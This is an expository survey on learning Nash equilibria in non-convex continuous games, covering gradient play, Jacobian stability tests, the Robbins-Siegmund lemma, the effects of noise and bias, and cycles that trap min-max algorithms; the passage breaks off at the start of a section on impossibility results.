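# Learning algorithms for Nash equilibria in games without convexity, and their robustness to noise and perturbations

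## Games, equilibria and learning when costs are not convex

In a game, several players each choose an action, and each incurs a cost that depends on everyone's choices. In a continuous game, the actions are continuous variables, such as prices, quantities of output or the weights of a neural network. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of actions, one per player, from which no player can lower its own cost by changing only its own action. The theory of learning in games studies whether players can reach a Nash equilibrium by playing repeatedly and adjusting to what they see, without anyone working out the equilibrium in advance.

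Most positive results assume that each player's cost is convex in its own action. A function is convex when the straight segment between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. Any point where a convex cost is lowest among its neighbours is therefore also where it is lowest overall. In a non-convex game, at least one player's cost is not convex in that player's own action. Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games*, give generative adversarial networks (pairs of neural networks that train against each other) and multi-agent reinforcement learning as examples. Their title has "non-concave" because their players maximise payoffs. A cost is a payoff with the sign flipped, so non-concave payoffs and non-convex costs describe the same games.

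### What convexity supplies

Number the players 1 to N. Player i picks an action xᵢ from a set Xᵢ of real vectors and pays cᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ), where x₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the others. Assume that each Xᵢ is compact (closed and bounded) and convex (it contains the segment between any two of its points), and that the costs have continuous derivatives. A best response to x₋ᵢ is an action that makes player i's cost as small as possible while the others stay put. At a Nash equilibrium x* all players play best responses at once:

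cᵢ(x*) ≤ cᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ*) for every player i and every xᵢ in Xᵢ.

A market with two firms is a simple example of a game with convex costs. The firms sell the same good and choose quantities x and y between 0 and 5. The price is 10 − x − y, and each unit costs 1 to make. Firm 1's cost in the game is the negative of its profit, x − x(10 − x − y) = x² + xy − 9x. This is convex in x with slope 2x + y − 9, so firm 1's best response is x = (9 − y)/2. By symmetry, firm 2's is y = (9 − x)/2. Both conditions hold only at x = y = 3, the Nash equilibrium.

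That calculation used convexity in two ways, the first of which was to guarantee that an equilibrium exists. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) traces existence theorems for games with convex costs on compact convex sets back to Debreu in 1952 and Rosen in 1965. The usual proof maps each profile to its set of best responses, then uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some profile belongs to its own set. The theorem requires these sets to be convex. With convex costs they are, because if two actions tie for best, every action between them does too. Without convexity, two actions can tie for best while those between them are worse, and then the theorem does not apply.

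The other job matters more for learning. A convex differentiable cost lies above each of its tangents, so

cᵢ(z, x₋ᵢ) ≥ cᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) + ∇ᵢcᵢ(x)·(z − xᵢ) for every z in Xᵢ,

where ∇ᵢcᵢ is the gradient of player i's cost in its own action. If that gradient is zero, the right-hand side is just the current cost, and no action anywhere does better. A player that knows nothing but the slope under its feet can therefore certify a best response.

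### Equilibria that a local search can recognise

Without convexity a zero slope certifies much less, and the literature has settled on two weaker notions. A local Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no player can lower its cost by a small change of its own action. A first-order equilibrium is a profile at which no player can lower its cost to first order by any feasible change of its own action. Write F(x) for the own-gradient field, the vector that lists each player's gradient of its own cost in its own action. Then x* is a first-order equilibrium when

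F(x*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every feasible profile x.

When each player's action is a number in an interval, the condition is easy to check. At an interior point, the slope of the player's cost with respect to their own action must be zero. At the left end the slope may also be positive, and at the right end it may also be negative, because the cost then decreases only in the direction that leaves the interval.

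First-order equilibria exist whether or not the costs are convex. *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek, 2026) gives a short proof. Each player takes a step against the gradient of its own cost and, if the step leaves its action set, moves to the nearest feasible point. This map is continuous and takes a compact convex set into itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, and its fixed points are exactly the first-order equilibria. If each player's cost is convex in its own action, these are also Nash equilibria.

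When costs are not convex, a first-order Nash equilibrium may be a poor outcome for the players. For example, a single player with cost −x² on [−1, 1] has zero slope at x = 0, where its cost is highest. Every Nash equilibrium is a local one and every local Nash equilibrium is a first-order one, but the converses are false. Second derivatives help distinguish local Nash equilibria from other first-order ones. At an interior local Nash equilibrium, each player's cost must curve upwards or have zero curvature in its own action. Zero slope and strict upward curvature are together sufficient. *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2014) develops conditions of this kind for very general action spaces.

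The term "local Nash equilibrium" can be confusing in the original papers. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the first-order notion. Cai and colleagues do the same, and use "strict local Nash equilibrium" for a profile that small moves cannot improve.

### The chase game

When costs are not convex, even a game with two players and one variable each can have no pure Nash equilibrium. Suppose player 1 picks x and player 2 picks y, both in [−1, 1]. Player 1 minimises −(x − y)², so it wants to be far from player 2. Player 2 minimises (x − y)², so it wants to be close to player 1. Cai and colleagues use this game as their example, and Kosohorská and colleagues use the same costs on [0, 1].

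Player 1's cost has slope −2(x − y) in x, and player 2's cost has the same slope in y. Both slopes are zero when x = y, so every profile on the diagonal is a first-order equilibrium. There are no others. If x > y, player 2's cost falls as y rises, and y can rise because it is below x. If x < y, the same argument applies with y falling.

This game has no Nash equilibrium in single actions. On the diagonal both players have cost 0, and player 1 can lower its cost to −1 or less by moving to the farther end of the interval, which is at least a distance of 1 away. Off the diagonal, player 2 can lower its cost by moving to x. The game has no local Nash equilibrium either, because any small step from the diagonal lowers player 1's cost, and off the diagonal a small step towards x lowers player 2's. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) gives an example on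 the whole plane, where there is no boundary, that also has no local or global Nash equilibrium. One such function is sin(x + y), which one player minimises through x and the other maximises through y. At each stationary point the curvatures in x and y are both +1 or both −1, but a local Nash equilibrium would need the curvature in x to be at least 0 and the curvature in y to be at most 0.

The game has no equilibrium in single actions (a "pure" equilibrium), but it has one if the players may randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, and a player who uses one minimises its expected cost. If player 1's action has mean m, player 2's expected cost at y is the variance of that action plus (m − y)², so player 2 does best to play y = m with certainty. Player 1 then does best at whichever end of the interval is farther from m. If m were positive, player 1 would always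 play −1, so the mean would be −1, a contradiction. A negative m fails in the same way. Hence m = 0, and player 1 must play −1 and +1 with probability 1/2 each while player 2 plays 0. Neither can improve, because player 1's expected cost of −1 is the lowest possible against y = 0, and player 2's expected cost of 1 + y² is smallest at y = 0. This is the only mixed equilibrium.

Mixed equilibria exist in every game with continuous costs and compact action sets, a result that Cai and colleagues trace to Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan. These equilibria can be complex. Two points are enough in the chase game, but Cai and colleagues also reproduce a 1959 example by Samuel Karlin, on [0, 1], whose only mixed equilibrium can have both players drawing uniformly from the whole interval. A learner that stores a finite list of actions can only approximate such an equilibrium.

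### Structures that substitute for convexity, or strengthen it

In a potential game, whenever one player moves alone, a single function Φ changes by the same amount as that player's cost. In a weighted potential game, the two changes are equal up to a positive factor for each player. The two-firm market is a potential game with Φ(x, y) = x² + y² + xy − 9x − 9y. If Φ is continuous and the set of joint strategies is compact, Φ has a global minimum. No player can lower its cost by moving alone from that point, since doing so would lower Φ, so the game has a pure Nash equilibrium even when the costs are not convex. A local minimum of Φ is a local Nash equilibrium but may not be a Nash equilibrium.

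A game is monotone if its own-gradient field F satisfies (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≥ 0 for all profiles x and y. When x and y differ only in player i's action, the inequality means that the slope of player i's cost never decreases along the line from y to x, so the cost is convex in player i's own action. The many theorems about monotone games therefore do not cover the non-convex games considered here.

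A weaker property, variational stability, can hold even when costs are not convex. An equilibrium x* is variationally stable if F(x)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 for all x, or for all x near x*, with equality only at equilibria, where F(x) collects the gradients of the players' costs with respect to their own actions. Geometrically, a step against the gradients never points away from x*. For example, suppose a player's cost is 1 − exp(−x²) on [−2, 2], whatever the others do. This cost is concave where |x| exceeds about 0.71, yet its slope times x is positive everywhere except at 0. *A Unified Stochastic Approximation Framework for Learning in Games* (Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher, 2022) bases much of its analysis on variational stability.

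The chase game has none of these structures. The monotonicity product between the profiles (1, 0) and (0, 0) is −2. The game also cannot have a potential, even a weighted one, because the players' incentives respond to each other's actions with opposite signs.

### What a player sees, and how it can be wrong

Learning rules differ in what a player must observe. Gradient methods need the slope of the player's own cost at the profile just played. Best-response methods need the others' actions and enough knowledge of the player's own cost function to minimise it against those actions. Under what Mertikopoulos and colleagues call payoff-based feedback, a player sees only the cost it has just incurred, so it can learn the slope only by trying slightly different actions and comparing the results. In most of these settings, no player knows the others' cost functions. Rules that do not use the others'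 cost functions are called uncoupled, and Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no uncoupled rule within a broad class reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game.

Whatever the player observes, it usually observes it badly. Mertikopoulos and colleagues split the signal that drives round t as

gₜ = F(xₜ) + Uₜ + bₜ.

Here Uₜ is measurement noise, random error whose mean is zero given everything that has happened so far, and bₜ is bias, systematic error that averaging does not remove. Suppose a player measures its slope with noise of standard deviation 1 and a bias of 0.1. The average of 100 measurements taken at the same profile has a random error of about 0.1, and the average of a million has one of about 0.001, but the bias is 0.1 in both. In payoff-based learning, probing farther from the current action increases the bias of the slope estimate, while probing closer magnifies any noise in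 the costs, because the player divides by the size of the probe.

Inexact computation and changes in the payoffs also cause errors, and neither comes from observation. A player that should play its best response may run an optimiser for a hundred steps and stop short of it. Because it stops short on the same side every time, the result often behaves like bias. When the payoffs change, players follow the rule exactly, but in a game slightly different from the one analysed. This can be the most damaging error of all. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that even a slight perturbation of the game may leave several standard gradient methods circling a loop that contains no equilibrium.

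### Senses of reaching an equilibrium

"The algorithm converges to equilibrium" can mean many things, and comparing two theorems often comes down to which of them each theorem proves.

A global guarantee holds from any initial profile, while a local one holds only from initial profiles near the equilibrium. In a non-convex game with several equilibria, a local guarantee for each may be the strongest result possible.

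Results also differ in what converges. Last-iterate convergence concerns the actions players take, while many older results concern only the running average of those actions. With convex costs, averaging usually does little harm, because the cost of the average action is at most the average of the costs. This can fail when costs are not convex. In the chase game, suppose player 2 stays at 0 while player 1 alternates between −1 and +1. Player 1's cost is −1 every round, the lowest possible, but its average action tends to 0, where its cost would be 0, the highest possible. The empirical distribution of play, half at −1 and half at +1, is the mixed equilibrium, whereas the average action is a first-order equilibrium that player 1 would immediately want to leave. Cai and colleagues therefore state their guarantees for gradient descent in terms of the empirical distribution of play, not the average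 or last action.

When learning is noisy, convergence with probability one (also called "almost sure" convergence) means that the sequence of actions converges on every run, except for a set of runs with total probability zero. Convergence with high probability means that the probability of not converging is at most a chosen tolerance, say 5%. Local guarantees under noise nearly always hold only with high probability, because an unlucky string of early errors can push the actions out of the region where the algorithm converges.

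Finally, a sequence may converge exactly to an equilibrium or only to a neighbourhood of one. With a constant bias, it usually reaches only a neighbourhood. For example, a player with cost x²/2 that measures its slope as x + 0.1 instead of x will settle at −0.1 rather than at the minimum, 0, however long it runs.

### The Robbins–Siegmund lemma

Many convergence proofs under noise follow the same pattern. One finds a non-negative quantity Vₜ that measures how far play is from equilibrium, shows that it falls on average apart from small errors, and concludes that it settles. The tool for the last step is a 1971 result of Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) state it in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* as follows, with the letters changed. Let Vₜ, Dₜ, eₜ and aₜ be non-negative and known by round t, and suppose that

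E[Vₜ₊₁ | history up to round t] ≤ (1 + aₜ)Vₜ − Dₜ + eₜ.

If Σaₜ and Σeₜ are finite with probability one, then with probability one Vₜ converges to a finite limit and ΣDₜ is finite.

If a non-negative quantity Vₜ can rise on average only through errors whose total is finite, it converges, and the total progress Dₜ is finite too. To prove this when nothing is random and aₜ = 0, add to Vₜ all the errors still to come. This sum never increases, because each round's error was already in it, and it cannot go below zero, so it converges. The errors still to come shrink to zero, so Vₜ converges to the same limit. Franci and Grammatico (2021), in *Convergence of sequences*, handle the factors 1 + aₜ by dividing by their running product, which stays bounded because Σaₜ is finite. The random case uses Doob's theorem on supermartingales, which are quantities that do not rise on average.

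The effect of the errors depends on their total, so it is not enough that they shrink. Errors whose sizes have a finite total are called summable perturbations. Errors of 1/t², for example, never add up to more than π²/6, about 1.64, and all the errors after round 1,000 together contribute less than 0.001. Errors of 1/t also shrink to zero, but their sum is about 7.5 after a thousand rounds and 14.4 after a million, and it grows without bound. If Vₜ starts at 1 and the algorithm makes no progress, errors of 1/t² raise it to about 2.64 in the limit, while errors of 1/t make it grow to infinity.

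To see where each kind of error enters, take Vₜ to be the squared distance from xₜ to an equilibrium x*, and let players step against their signals, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜgₜ, with step size γₜ. Expanding the square gives

E[Vₜ₊₁ | history] ≤ Vₜ − 2γₜF(xₜ)·(xₜ − x*) + 2γₜ‖bₜ‖‖xₜ − x*‖ + γₜ²E[‖gₜ‖² | history].

Projecting back onto the action sets never increases the distance to the equilibrium, and variational stability keeps the product in the progress term non-negative. Because the noise has zero mean, in expectation it contributes only to the γₜ² term, while bias contributes at order γₜ. With steps of 1/t, bounded noise therefore adds errors of order 1/t², which are summable, and a constant bias adds errors of order 1/t, which are not.

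The lemma alone does not guarantee that Vₜ tends to zero. Franci and Grammatico give the example of a sequence that alternates forever between x₀ and −x₀. Its distance from 0 is constant and so converges, but the sequence does not. The limit of Vₜ must be zero if the progress term is Dₜ = γₜVₜ and the γₜ sum to infinity, because a positive limit would make ΣDₜ infinite, contradicting the lemma. *An abstract effective convergence theorem for stochastic processes* (2025) treats this as the typical case in applications. Often, though, the progress term is only γₜ times some other gap, such as how far the profile is from satisfying the first-order condition. A companion result in *Stochastic Krasnoselskii-Mann Iterations* (2026) then shows that the smallest gap so far tends to zero, which does not guarantee that the gap in the latest round does.

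Liu and colleagues study errors that are not summable. The errors have size ξγₜ against progress of αγₜVₜ, where the γₜ have an infinite sum and their squares a finite one. Without randomness, Vₜ converges to the interval from 0 to ξ/α, a neighbourhood of the target. With randomness, Vₜ can be unbounded even when the average error is no larger. In their counterexample, γₜ = (t + 1)^(−3/4), and the error is (t + 1)^(1/4) with probability 1/(t + 1) and zero otherwise. The average error is γₜ, but the jumps recur forever and keep growing. Liu and colleagues recover convergence to the interval by requiring that Vₜ change in one round by at most a constant times γₜ(Vₜ + 1), which rules out such jumps.

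Robbins and Siegmund also proved an inequality that underlies local guarantees, and *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) restates it. With aₜ = 0, the probability that Vₜ ever reaches a level R is at most

(V₀ + the expected total of the errors) / R.

Suppose the conditions needed for convergence hold only where V is below 1, play starts at V₀ = 0.01, and the expected total error is 0.04. Then play leaves this region with probability at most 5%. On all other runs, the convergence argument applies just as it would if the conditions held everywhere.

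## Gradient play: each player follows its own slope

In gradient play, every player computes the slope of its own cost in its own action and steps downhill. With a step size γ > 0, all players update at once:

xᵢ ← xᵢ − γ∇ᵢcᵢ(x) for every player i, or x ← x − γF(x) for the whole profile.

As γ shrinks, the path of play approaches a solution of the differential equation dx/dt = −F(x). The discrete and continuous versions rest at the same profiles, those where F(x) = 0. If actions can be any real numbers, these are exactly the first-order equilibria. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) fits the training of generative adversarial networks, multi-agent policy gradient and several bandit algorithms into this form. It also shows that some Nash equilibria do not attract gradient play and that some profiles that attract it are not Nash equilibria,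 which can be seen even in games with two variables.

### The Jacobian test

Near a rest point x*, the field F is almost linear, with F(x) ≈ J(x − x*). The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of F at x*. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which player i's slope changes as player j's action changes.

If all the slopes came from a single function, J would be its matrix of second derivatives, which is symmetric and has real eigenvalues. Play could then only descend that function. In a game, row i of J comes from player i's cost and row j from player j's, so the two entries that link a pair of players generally differ. J is symmetric everywhere only in a potential game. Without symmetry, the eigenvalues can be complex and play can rotate.

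In continuous time, a deviation along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ evolves as e^(−λt). Play returns to x* from every nearby start if all eigenvalues have positive real part, and some deviation grows if one of them has negative real part. In discrete play, each round multiplies the deviation by 1 − γλ. Since

|1 − γλ|² = 1 − 2γ Re λ + γ²|λ|²,

the deviation shrinks exactly when γ < 2 Re λ / |λ|². The step size must satisfy this for every eigenvalue. If Re λ is negative, no positive step size does.

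With two players and one variable each, stability can be checked without computing eigenvalues. Let the rows of J be (a₁, k₁) and (k₂, a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the curvatures of the players' costs in their own actions, and k₁ and k₂ measure how each player's slope responds to the other's action. The rest point attracts nearby play if a₁ + a₂ > 0 and a₁a₂ > k₁k₂. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues, 2020) uses this test to give a full classification of such games. At a local Nash equilibrium where both costs curve strictly upwards, the first condition always holds. The second fails when k₁ and k₂ have the same sign and their product is at least a₁a₂.

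### A Nash equilibrium that repels play

Suppose player 1 picks x to minimize c₁ = x²/2 + xy, and player 2 picks y to minimize c₂ = y²/2 + 4xy. Each cost is convex in the player's own action, and the slopes x + y and 4x + y are both zero only at the origin, so the origin is the only Nash equilibrium. The Jacobian has rows (1, 1) and (4, 1), so k₁k₂ = 4 exceeds a₁a₂ = 1. Its eigenvalues are 3, with eigenvector (1, 2), and −1, with eigenvector (1, −2).

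Each round of gradient play multiplies the part of the deviation along (1, 2) by 1 − 3γ and the part along (1, −2) by 1 + γ. Suppose γ = 0.1 and play starts at (0.01, 0), which is the sum of 0.005 times each eigenvector. After 50 rounds the first part is negligible, while the second has grown by a factor of about 117, so play is near (0.59, −1.17). A smaller step size slows this growth but does not stop it.

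The failure has nothing to do with convexity in a player's own action, since both costs have it. Nor is it a failure of potential. The game has the weighted potential Φ = 2x² + 4xy + y²/2, whose slope in x is four times player 1's and whose slope in y equals player 2's. Along either axis Φ is lowest at the origin, and a Nash equilibrium requires nothing more than that. Along the diagonal (t, −2t), however, Φ equals −4t². The equilibrium is a saddle of the potential, and gradient play goes down the side of it. (If the players took turns and each minimised fully, they would be running block coordinate descent on Φ.)

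On the whole plane this descent never ends. If both actions must stay in [−1, 1], the game gains two more Nash equilibria, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and play that leaves the origin settles at one of them. Both players do better there, with costs of −0.5 and −3.5 instead of 0 each at the origin. Mazumdar and colleagues prove more generally that in a potential game with smooth costs, if gradient play with small enough steps from a random start converges, it almost surely converges to a local minimum of the potential. Failing to reach a particular Nash equilibrium is therefore often no loss in a potential game, but this reassurance does not extend to other games.

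### An equilibrium that attracts play only if the steps are small

Now let c₁ = x²/2 + 2xy and c₂ = y²/2 − 2xy. The Jacobian has rows (1, 2) and (−2, 1), with eigenvalues 1 ± 2i, so the limit on the step size is 2·1/5 = 0.4. Each round rotates the profile around the origin and multiplies its distance from the origin by √(1 − 2γ + 5γ²). This factor is 0.92 at γ = 0.1 and reaches its minimum of 0.89 at γ = 0.2. At γ = 0.4 it is 1, and play moves around a circle forever. At γ = 0.5 it is 1.12, and play spirals outwards.

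Either player could use any step size below 2 if the other's action were fixed, but the interaction lowers this limit to 0.4. Replacing 2 with 10 in both costs would lower it to 2/101, or about 0.02. Rotation therefore makes large steps unstable in discrete time, although in continuous time it can only help stability, because opposed responses make k₁k₂ negative.

*Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) bounds the number of rounds gradient play needs to get close to an equilibrium. Let S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 be the symmetric part of the Jacobian. On a ball around the equilibrium where S is positive definite, let α be the smallest eigenvalue of S² and β the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ. With step size √α/β, play that starts within distance r of the equilibrium is within ε after at most 2(β/α) log(r/ε) rounds, rounded up.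 In the rotation game, α = 1 and β = 5, so this step size is 0.2, which is also the best one. The bound for going from distance 1 to 0.01 is 47 rounds, and play actually takes 42.

Without the players' own curvature, the costs are c₁ = xy and c₂ = −xy, and the eigenvalues are ±i. Gradient play then doesn't converge at any step size γ, because each round multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by √(1 + γ²). The same thing happens around the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. *Agentic Markets* (2025) shows this outward spiral at a step size of 0.05.

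### Unequal learning rates

When each player has its own step size γᵢ, row i of J is multiplied by γᵢ. For two players with one variable each, this changes little. The scaling multiplies the determinant a₁a₂ − k₁k₂ by γ₁γ₂, so its sign stays the same, and the trace stays positive at a Nash equilibrium with upward curvature. An attracting Nash equilibrium therefore remains attracting if the steps are small, and the saddle game remains a saddle whatever the two step sizes are.

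With more variables per player, this protection disappears. Let player 1 choose u and v with cost u²/2 + 5v² − uy + vy, and let player 2 choose y with cost 0.05y² + uy + 5vy. The origin is the only Nash equilibrium, and it attracts play when both players use the same small step size. If player 2 moves more than about 2.9 times as fast as player 1, the origin repels play. When y rises, v adjusts quickly and pushes y further out, while u adjusts slowly and pulls it back. If player 2 is fast enough, y moves away before u has adjusted enough to stop it.

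Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games*, generalise learning rates to any symmetric positive-definite matrix that multiplies the gradients. Such a matrix does not move any rest point, because the gradients there are zero, but it can change which ones attract play. It can make an attracting rest point unstable exactly when S has a negative eigenvalue. In zero-sum games S is positive definite at every Nash equilibrium with strict upward curvature, so no rescaling can make one unstable. Rescaling can change the number of unstable directions only by an even number, so it cannot stabilise an equilibrium with a single unstable direction, like the one in the saddle game.

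Mahesh and colleagues use this effect to steer play away from an undesired equilibrium. In a smoothed stag hunt, two hunters choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Plain gradient play reached the better stag equilibrium from 36 of 81 starts and the hare equilibrium from the other 45. When a matrix mixed the two hunters' gradients, all 81 starts reached the stag equilibrium. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma with five variables per player, a matrix that transformed each player's gradient separately led all 120 starts to the chosen equilibrium, compared with 60 under plain gradient play. The designer must know both equilibria and their Jacobians beforehand, and the gradients in these experiments had no noise.

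The sign of S also separates attraction from variational stability. Mazumdar and colleagues treat the two as equivalent at Nash equilibria of smooth games, but they are not equivalent under Euclidean distance. In the game with costs c₁ = x²/2 and c₂ = y²/2 + 10xy, both eigenvalues of the Jacobian are 1, so the origin attracts play. But a step from (1, −1) with γ = 0.1 leads to (0.9, −1.9), which is farther from the origin, and F(x)·(x − x*) is −8 at (1, −1), which violates the inequality that defines variational stability. Weighting player 1's squared deviation 100 times as heavily restores the inequality. The equivalence holds only if the distance can be chosen to suit the game.

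Other rules can reach some equilibria that gradient play cannot. In finite games, players whose rules keep extra internal state can learn a given mixed equilibrium even when their rules differ, according to *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025). Simpler rules have limits similar to those of gradient play. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) proves that smoothed best-response dynamics cannot approximate mixed equilibria that fail a uniform stability condition.

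### Attracting profiles that are not equilibria

Suppose player 1 chooses x to minimise f = x² + 2xy + y²/2 and player 2 chooses y to maximise it. When x = 0, player 2's cost is −f = −y²/2, which is highest at y = 0. The origin still attracts gradient play. The Jacobian has rows (2, 2) and (−2, −1), so its trace is 1 and its determinant is 2, both positive.

When y drifts upwards, player 1 lowers x towards −y. That changes player 2's slope from −y, which would carry y further up, to +y, which brings it back. Player 1 always moves before y gets far, so y returns to 0 even though 0 is player 2's worst reply to x = 0. If player 2 steps more than twice as fast as player 1, however, the trace turns negative and the origin repels play. When x and y can take any real value, this game has no Nash equilibrium, since player 2 can lower its cost without limit by moving y far away.

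Mazumdar and colleagues construct families of such games, both zero-sum and general. In the second part of their study, which covers vector actions, Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) confirm which of the two errors can occur in each class of games. In zero-sum games, every Nash equilibrium with strict upward curvature attracts play, but other profiles may attract it too. In potential games, every attracting rest point is a local Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria repel play. General games can have both errors.

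### Why play almost surely avoids a saddle, and what noise changes

In the saddle game, gradient play converges to the origin only from starts on the line y = 2x, where the deviation has no component along (1, −2). A line has zero area, so a randomly chosen start misses it with probability one. Mazumdar and colleagues extend this to any smooth game in which the Jacobian's norm never exceeds L and every step size is below 1/L. By the stable manifold theorem, the starts near a saddle that converge to it lie on a surface of lower dimension, which has zero volume. With these step sizes the update is smooth and invertible, so the set of profiles that reach that surface after any number of rounds also has zero volume. Gradient play from a random start therefore almost surely does not converge to a saddle, even if the saddle is a Nash equilibrium and the start is drawn from a tiny ball around it.

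Noise removes even the exceptional starts. Let sₜ be the component along (1, −2) and ξₜ the measurement noise in that direction. Then sₜ₊₁ = (1 + γ)sₜ − γξₜ, and unrolling this gives

s_T = (1 + γ)^T · [s₀ − γ Σₜ ξₜ/(1 + γ)^(t+1)], summing over t from 0 to T − 1.

The sum converges to a random number, because later errors count for less and less. With γ = 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 1, γ times that number has a standard deviation of about 0.22. Play stays near the saddle only if this product equals s₀ exactly, which has probability zero when the noise is continuously distributed. Mazumdar and colleagues prove the same for general smooth games with step sizes whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum. They assume that the noise has bounded variance and does not vanish in any direction, and that play stays bounded.

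Near an attracting equilibrium, the rule shrinks old errors from noise instead of amplifying them. In the rotation game, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each slope and a constant step size γ, the mean squared distance from the origin settles at 2γ/(2 − 5γ). The root-mean-square distance is about 0.10 at γ = 0.01, 0.37 at γ = 0.1, and 4 at γ = 0.39, where play would still converge without noise. A constant bias moves the rest point, as it does for a single player, but doesn't change its stability. If player 1 always reads its slope 0.1 too high, play in the rotation game settles around (−0.02, −0.04). In the saddle game, the same bias only moves the saddle.

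### Linear-quadratic games

How much these avoidance results matter depends partly on how often saddle equilibria occur. The best evidence that they are not rare comes from linear-quadratic games, in which several controllers steer one system. With two players, the state z follows z(t + 1) = Az(t) + B₁u₁(t) + B₂u₂(t). Player i uses a linear policy uᵢ = −Kᵢz, and its action is the matrix Kᵢ. Each player's cost is quadratic in the state and its own control, summed over time.

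*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) shows that linear quadratic games are not convex, because the matrices that keep the system stable do not form a convex set. Even so, a rest point of gradient play is a full Nash equilibrium if the system is stable there and the starting states vary in every direction. With the others fixed, each player faces a standard control problem in which a zero gradient implies an optimum. The remaining danger is that the equilibrium is a saddle point of gradient play.

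The 2018 paper tested games with two players and a two-dimensional state, drawing the entries of A at random between 0 and 1, with 1,000 draws for each setting of the costs. In the worst setting, about a quarter of the games had a Nash equilibrium that was a saddle, which policy gradient almost surely avoids. In the 2019 simulations, play that did not reach the equilibrium went into a stable cycle, and the average over the cycle was not a Nash equilibrium either.

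Later work has found conditions under which policy gradient does succeed. *Policy Optimization finds Nash Equilibrium in Regularized General-Sum LQ Games* (2024) describes two from earlier papers. One is a condition on the random disturbances to the state. The other, diagonal dominance, is more general and limits the terms that couple the players relative to each player's own terms. The paper itself adds a relative-entropy penalty to the costs, which changes the game being solved. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026) does not use gradients. Each player fits a model of the system that ignores the others and then optimises against that model. Under a stability condition this converges almost surely to the Nash equilibrium, but the paper's simulations show lasting oscillations when the equilibrium is not globally stable.

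### Cycles that trap a whole family of algorithms

Cycles are not limited to control problems. With one variable per player, any smooth vector field is the own-gradient field of some game, because integrating each component with respect to the matching player's action gives that player's cost. Gradient play can therefore show any behavior that a smooth vector field can produce. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry mention the Van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a cycle, as a two-player game, and the chaotic Lorenz system as a three-player game.

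*The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) examines whether more sophisticated algorithms escape such cycles in zero-sum games. It covers gradient play with noise, versions in which players alternate, and the extra-gradient method, which takes a trial step, measures the gradient there and applies it from the original point. All of these follow the differential equation dx/dt = −F(x) up to noise and bias. Suppose the biases shrink to zero, and that the step sizes times the bias sizes and the squared step sizes times the noise variance both have finite sums. Then play almost surely converges to a set whose points the differential equation can keep revisiting if arbitrarily small errors are allowed, such as a rest point or a cycle. If play starts close enough to an attracting set and the steps are small enough, it converges to that set with probability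 as close to one as desired.

An attracting set need not contain any rest point. Suppose one player chooses x to minimise xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4) and the other chooses y to maximise it, with ε small and positive. In continuous time, dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x + ε(y − y³), so half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate ε(y² − y⁴). On a circle of radius r, y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8. The average rate is zero when r² = 4/3, positive inside that circle and negative outside. Play that starts anywhere except at the origin, the only rest point, ends up circling the origin at a distance of about 1.15.

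The extra-gradient method also gets caught in the cycle, although it spirals into the origin when ε = 0. Its inward pull is proportional to the step size, so as the steps shrink, the pull eventually becomes weaker than the fixed outward push of order ε. The cycle does not keep the players from an equilibrium in this game, because the maximising player would leave the origin anyway. But it shows that success on purely bilinear games is weak evidence of how a method will behave in other games.

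In a second example from Hsieh and colleagues, a rest point near (0.08, 0.4) attracts play, but an unstable cycle surrounds it and a stable cycle lies farther out. Noisy algorithms that start outside the unstable cycle are very unlikely to get inside it. Hsieh and colleagues call the rest point desirable, but it fails the curvature test for a local Nash equilibrium. The function curves upwards in y there (by about 0.37), so the maximising player would gain by moving. Averaging the actions over time did not help, since the average could settle at a profile that is not a rest point. Adaptive step-size methods such as Adam, common in neural-network training, also failed on both examples. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such cycles arise in the training of large generative adversarial networks.

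## Impossibility results: what no learning rule of a given type can do

The cycles that Hsieh and colleagues found trap many gradient methods, but a better-designed rule might still avoid them. Several theorems set limits on every rule of a given type. Topological results show that in some games, no continuous rule that rests at every equilibrium can also bring play to the equilibria from every starting point and keep it near them. A theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell limits what players can achieve when they adjust without using each other's cost functions. Hardness results from computer science limit speed, since a rule that converges may still need impractically many steps. A game can be subject to one of these limits and not the others.

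### A game whose equilibria form a loop

Soleymani and colleagues build their main example by adding one term to a three-dimensional chase game. Players 1 and 2 choose points x and y in the cube [0, 1]³, with costs

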